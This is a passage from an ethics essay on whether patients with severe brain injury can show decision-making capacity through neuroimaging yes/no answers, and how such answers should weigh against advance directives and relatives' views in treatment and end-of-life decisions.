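In 2013, Peterson and colleagues argued that researchers could in principle assess capacity through neuroimaging. They proposed breaking each ability into simpler functions and testing those. To understand medical information, for example, a patient has to sustain attention, store information and form new memories. Weijer and colleagues, including Peterson and Adrian Owen, extend this approach to appreciation, which may require patients to know where and when they are, grasp the order of events, and see that information concerns them. A team would first check that a patient has the functions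 needed for any decision, then ask about the particular decision.

This plan would let the team spread the tests over several days. Some might not require the patient to answer, because a passive scan can show whether the brain is processing speech. But a patient can have all the simpler functions and still lack capacity. People who insist after a stroke that their paralyzed arm works, for example, may have good attention and memory. The second step would therefore have to settle most cases, and it uses closed questions to test appreciation and reasoning, the abilities such questions test least well.

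Critics hold that yes-or-no answers can't establish capacity. According to Weijer and colleagues, these critics object that the patient can only answer yes or no and can't ask questions. The philosopher Walter Glannon has raised such doubts, as has Bendtsen (2013) in writing about end-of-life care.

The objection is persuasive for present methods but seems too strong as a general rule. Doctors can establish that a person with locked-in syndrome has capacity even if he can only signal "yes" and "no" with his eyes. They can ask him hundreds of questions, and he can spell out a reason or a question of his own by signaling "yes" to letters, as the man with the implant did. A scanner provides only about ten answers an hour, and the patient may be exhausted by the end of it. A faster and more accurate channel would answer much of the objection, though it would not help a patient whose injury has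 damaged his reasoning.

Others would let patients make simple choices but not end-of-life ones. Istace thinks decisions such as whether to have a painkiller might be suitable, because a mistake does less harm. Peterson and his colleagues take a similar position in practice. Their 2013 article was optimistic, but they wrote in it that neuroimaging should not yet be used for invasive procedures or end-of-life decisions, and their 2022 proposal concerns low-stakes decisions and the expression of preferences. So for now the dispute with the critics is mainly about small decisions. The 2026 EEG studies described earlier don't change this, because neither produced answers reliable enough to test capacity.

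Istace adds that depression or delusions can affect a decision even when a patient's memory and logic are sound. Most people with major depression reportedly have capacity, so the diagnosis alone does not show that a patient lacks it, but depression can impair appreciation. Istace suggests adapting psychiatric questionnaires to yes-or-no answers and using them before any decision with a major impact. With five-minute scans and only one question per item, one of the suggested questionnaires, the 21-item Beck Depression Inventory, would take an hour and three quarters. The other, the Symptom Checklist 90, would take seven and a half hours.

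Istace also raises a circular problem, taken from Stout. Brain imaging requires consent, but the patient can't consent until someone has scanned him. Since the scan carries little physical risk, a relative can reasonably agree to it on the patient's behalf. The team could then ask early on, "Do you want to go on answering questions?" Some patients may want to be left alone, and answering no is one of the few ways they could get anyone to stop.

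### How much proof a decision needs

Most people on both sides accept that a more serious decision requires more proof of capacity. This can mean that the patient must show greater ability, or that the team must be more certain it has read his answers correctly.

Requiring more certainty about a patient's answer is easy to justify when a mistake would do more harm. A misread answer about the television might make him miss a hockey game, but a misread answer about a ventilator could kill him. It is less clear that the patient should need greater ability when more is at stake. Whether to accept resuscitation if one's heart stops is a grave decision but simple to understand, while choosing between two painkillers with different side effects is a minor decision but a complicated one. It would make more sense for the required ability to depend on how complicated the decision is.

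People also disagree about whether refusing treatment should require more proof of capacity than accepting it. In 1984, the ethicist James Drane proposed a sliding scale on which a patient needs little capacity to accept a safe and effective treatment and a great deal to refuse it. Doctors often apply this standard informally. For example, Baruth and Lapid (2017) discuss how to assess a woman with stage II breast cancer who refuses further treatment. Probably no one would have questioned her capacity if she had agreed to it.

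The main argument for a stricter test when a patient refuses treatment is that a mistaken refusal can be fatal, while a patient who mistakenly accepts antibiotics can stop taking them. The main argument against it is that both choices involve the same facts. If a man doesn't understand pneumonia well enough to refuse antibiotics, he doesn't understand it well enough to accept them either, and his doctors are accepting his answer only because they agree with it.

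The argument against is more convincing about the patient's ability to decide, while the argument for is more convincing about how certain the team must be of his answer. A patient should have to understand as much to say "yes" as to say "no". But before acting on either answer, the team should ask what would happen if it had misread him and whether it could undo the result. This means being more careful with a refusal of antibiotics and with a "yes" to a risky brain operation.

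Requiring very strong evidence of a refusal makes it more likely that a real refusal will be missed. Suppose that the team reads each answer with 80% accuracy, its errors are independent, and it withholds treatment only after reading five refusals in a row. A patient who wants the treatment then has a 0.03% chance of losing it through misreading, but a patient who refuses it has only a 33% chance of having his refusal accepted. Otherwise, the decision goes to someone else, who may well continue a treatment that the patient has tried to refuse.

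### When the scan, the directive and the family disagree

Very few patients will ever be able to contradict their relatives through a scanner. In *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* (2020), Graham notes that only a handful of research institutions in the world use functional neuroimaging to look for covert awareness. For nearly everyone else, treatment decisions will continue to depend on written directives and relatives.

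When a patient has capacity, his present choice normally overrides anything he wrote earlier. When he lacks it, his representative is supposed to follow the wishes he expressed before, or act in his best interests if he expressed none. Neither rule works well for a patient who can answer a few questions but whose capacity nobody has been able to establish.

In a hypothetical case, a woman writes at 50 that she wants no tube feeding if she is ever in a permanent vegetative state. Five years later she has a car accident, and doctors give her that diagnosis. Her husband asks them to follow the directive. A scan then shows that she can answer questions, and when the team asks whether she wants them to keep feeding her, she answers "yes".

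They should go on feeding her, at least for now. She was writing about a state without awareness, and she is aware. It doesn't follow that she would have wanted to live in her actual condition, since some people would find it worse to be aware. But the team may have misread her "yes", and it can ask her again only if she is still alive.

If her answer is "no", it agrees with her directive, and each makes the other more credible. Suppose the directive alone makes it 80% likely that she would refuse the tube in her present condition. A "no" from a scan that is read with 80% accuracy raises this to 94%. That still doesn't establish capacity, and it isn't enough to justify ending her life without asking again and finding out whether she understood the question. But if her husband now wants to continue, he has to explain why he is setting aside both what she wrote and the answer she seems to be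 giving.

In a third case, she wrote no directive and answers "no", but her husband is sure that she would want to live. The team should continue feeding her but treat her "no" as a sign that something may be wrong. The tube may hurt, she may be lonely, or she may have thought they were asking whether she wanted lunch. Several of these problems can be fixed, and another question or two might identify one.

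Relatives can help a patient decide without deciding for him, which is a form of supported decision-making. Peterson and his colleagues suggest that people close to the patient could say whether an answer from the scan fits his values and propose follow-up questions. A daughter may know, for instance, that her father has been frightened of ventilators since his brother died on one.

Accepting a patient's answer only when the relatives approve of it is a problem, because someone who has lived with a severe injury for ten years may no longer want what his family remembers him wanting. If doctors treat every such change as a symptom, they will accept answers only from patients whose wishes have stayed the same. Doctors have good reason to ask more questions when an answer surprises them, but surprise is a poor reason to dismiss it.

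The physician and ethicist Joseph Fins proposes mosaic decision-making, in which a team of people with different degrees of authority decides together, and the patient's share grows as his abilities return. This suits a patient whose capacity is partial or uncertain, because nobody has to declare him fully capable or incapable. The team still has to settle the hard question of how much his answer counts against the others'.

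In 2025, the philosopher Matthew Owen (not the neuroscientist Adrian Owen) and the anesthesia researchers Hight and Hudetz argued in *Neural Voices of Patients with Severe Brain Injury?* that members of such a team can disagree about how much authority to give neural answers because they hold different views of the mind. Brain activity counts as a reply only if the patient's intention to reply produced it. According to one common view, conscious intentions depend on the brain but are distinct from anything physical in it. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that, on this view, intentions cause nothing, because the earlier activity of nerve cells is already enough to cause the later activity. If he is right, someone who holds this view has no grounds for reading the activity as an intended answer. Owen, Hight and Hudetz recommend a different theory, derived from Aristotle's account of form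 and matter, on which an intention can explain the activity.

The argument is valid, but it gives no reason to distrust scanned answers in particular. Nerve cells also move the muscles when a healthy person nods or signs a consent form, so Kim's problem would undermine those choices too. The better reasons to give a scanned answer less authority are that researchers may misread it and that they know less about the patient's abilities.

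There is also a legal argument for giving patients more say, based on Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which grants disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The UN committee that monitors the convention takes this to rule out any system in which someone else decides for a disabled person. Istace considers this unworkable, because somebody has to decide for a patient who clearly and persistently cannot, and would keep substitute decisions as a last resort. But Istace agrees with Byram and colleagues that the article could oblige states to provide neuroimaging to patients who need it to exercise their rights. This is a reasonable demand for the few patients who have already shown that they can answer, but for other patients the test usually finds nothing.

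### What outsiders guess about these lives

If the patient can't decide, other people have to judge whether the patient's life is worth continuing, and their own feelings about such a life are a poor guide. Graham cites a survey in which 82% of healthcare professionals said they would not want to be kept alive in a vegetative state, and 62% said the same about a minimally conscious state. In a survey of the general public, 64% said they would not want to be kept alive in a vegetative state. For the minimally conscious state, 41% would prefer to be allowed to die and 36% were unsure.

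Graham attributes such answers partly to the focusing illusion. When people imagine having a disability, they think about what they would lose and overlook what would stay the same. They also underestimate how much they would adapt, for example by changing what they hope for.

The 72% figure for happiness among locked-in people in the previous section comes from a 2011 survey by Marie-Aurélie Bruno and her colleagues. They invited 168 members of the French association for locked-in syndrome to take part, and 91 (54%) responded. The researchers left out 26 who had not given usable answers about their quality of life. Of the remaining 65, 47 described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy.

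Most people would probably have guessed that fewer were happy. But the researchers know the answers of only 65 of the 168 people they invited. The 47 who said they were happy are 28% of everyone invited, and the rest of the membership could be much less happy, or about as happy. People who have joined an association and have someone to help them with a questionnaire may also be better off than those who haven't.

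Although most respondents to the survey were happy, 58% did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and 7% wanted euthanasia. If the same people answered both questions, at least three in ten were happy and still didn't want resuscitation. So a doctor who learned through a scan that a patient was content could not infer that he would want every treatment.

These percentages can't be applied to covertly aware patients, who may have damaged memory or emotions and may have spent years among people who didn't know they were listening. They have had much less opportunity to adapt in the ways Graham describes, because nobody has been able to ask them what would help.

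Graham claims only that outsiders should not presume that such a life is worse than death. Some ethicists argue that discovering awareness strengthens the case for letting a patient die, since an aware patient can suffer. Graham replies that death normally harms a person, so those who recommend it must provide evidence, and a healthy person's horror at the idea of living this way is not enough. The survey supports Graham's limited claim, though the best evidence about any one patient would be that patient's own answer.

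### Whether anyone has asked a patient if he wants to live

No published account seems to describe researchers using brain imaging to ask a patient with a disorder of consciousness whether he wanted to live or die. According to the magazine Nautilus, Adrian Owen did not ask Scott Routley whether he wanted to die. The Tübingen group came closest when it played the statement "I love to live" to people with ALS in the study that was later retracted.

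Weijer and colleagues, from Owen's group, agree with critics that a patient's capacity must be established before anyone asks him a question such as whether he would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest. Istace thinks it would be too speculative to say whether neuroimaging alone could ever settle an end-of-life decision, and expects representatives to remain important in these decisions.

The case for asking patients is that other people are already making the decision for them. Weijer and colleagues cite a study of Canadian trauma centers in which 70% of deaths after a severe brain injury followed the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. Half of the deaths occurred within 72 hours, which leaves hardly any time to find out whether a patient can follow a command, let alone test his capacity to decide. There is no such hurry with a patient who has been stable for years, so it is harder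 to justify never asking him.

"Do you want to live?" would still be a bad question to start with. A patient who answers "no" may mean that he wants to die, that he can't bear staying in this ward, or that his hip hurts. It would be kinder and more informative to ask first about pain, boredom, company and the television, change whatever can be changed, and see whether he does better. If he then refused treatment, he would be doing so under the best conditions anyone could offer him.

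The team would also have to decide beforehand how to respond to a "no". Under a rule like the one in the London, Ontario, study, which keeps answers from the patient's doctors, the team could do nothing if a patient said he wanted to die.
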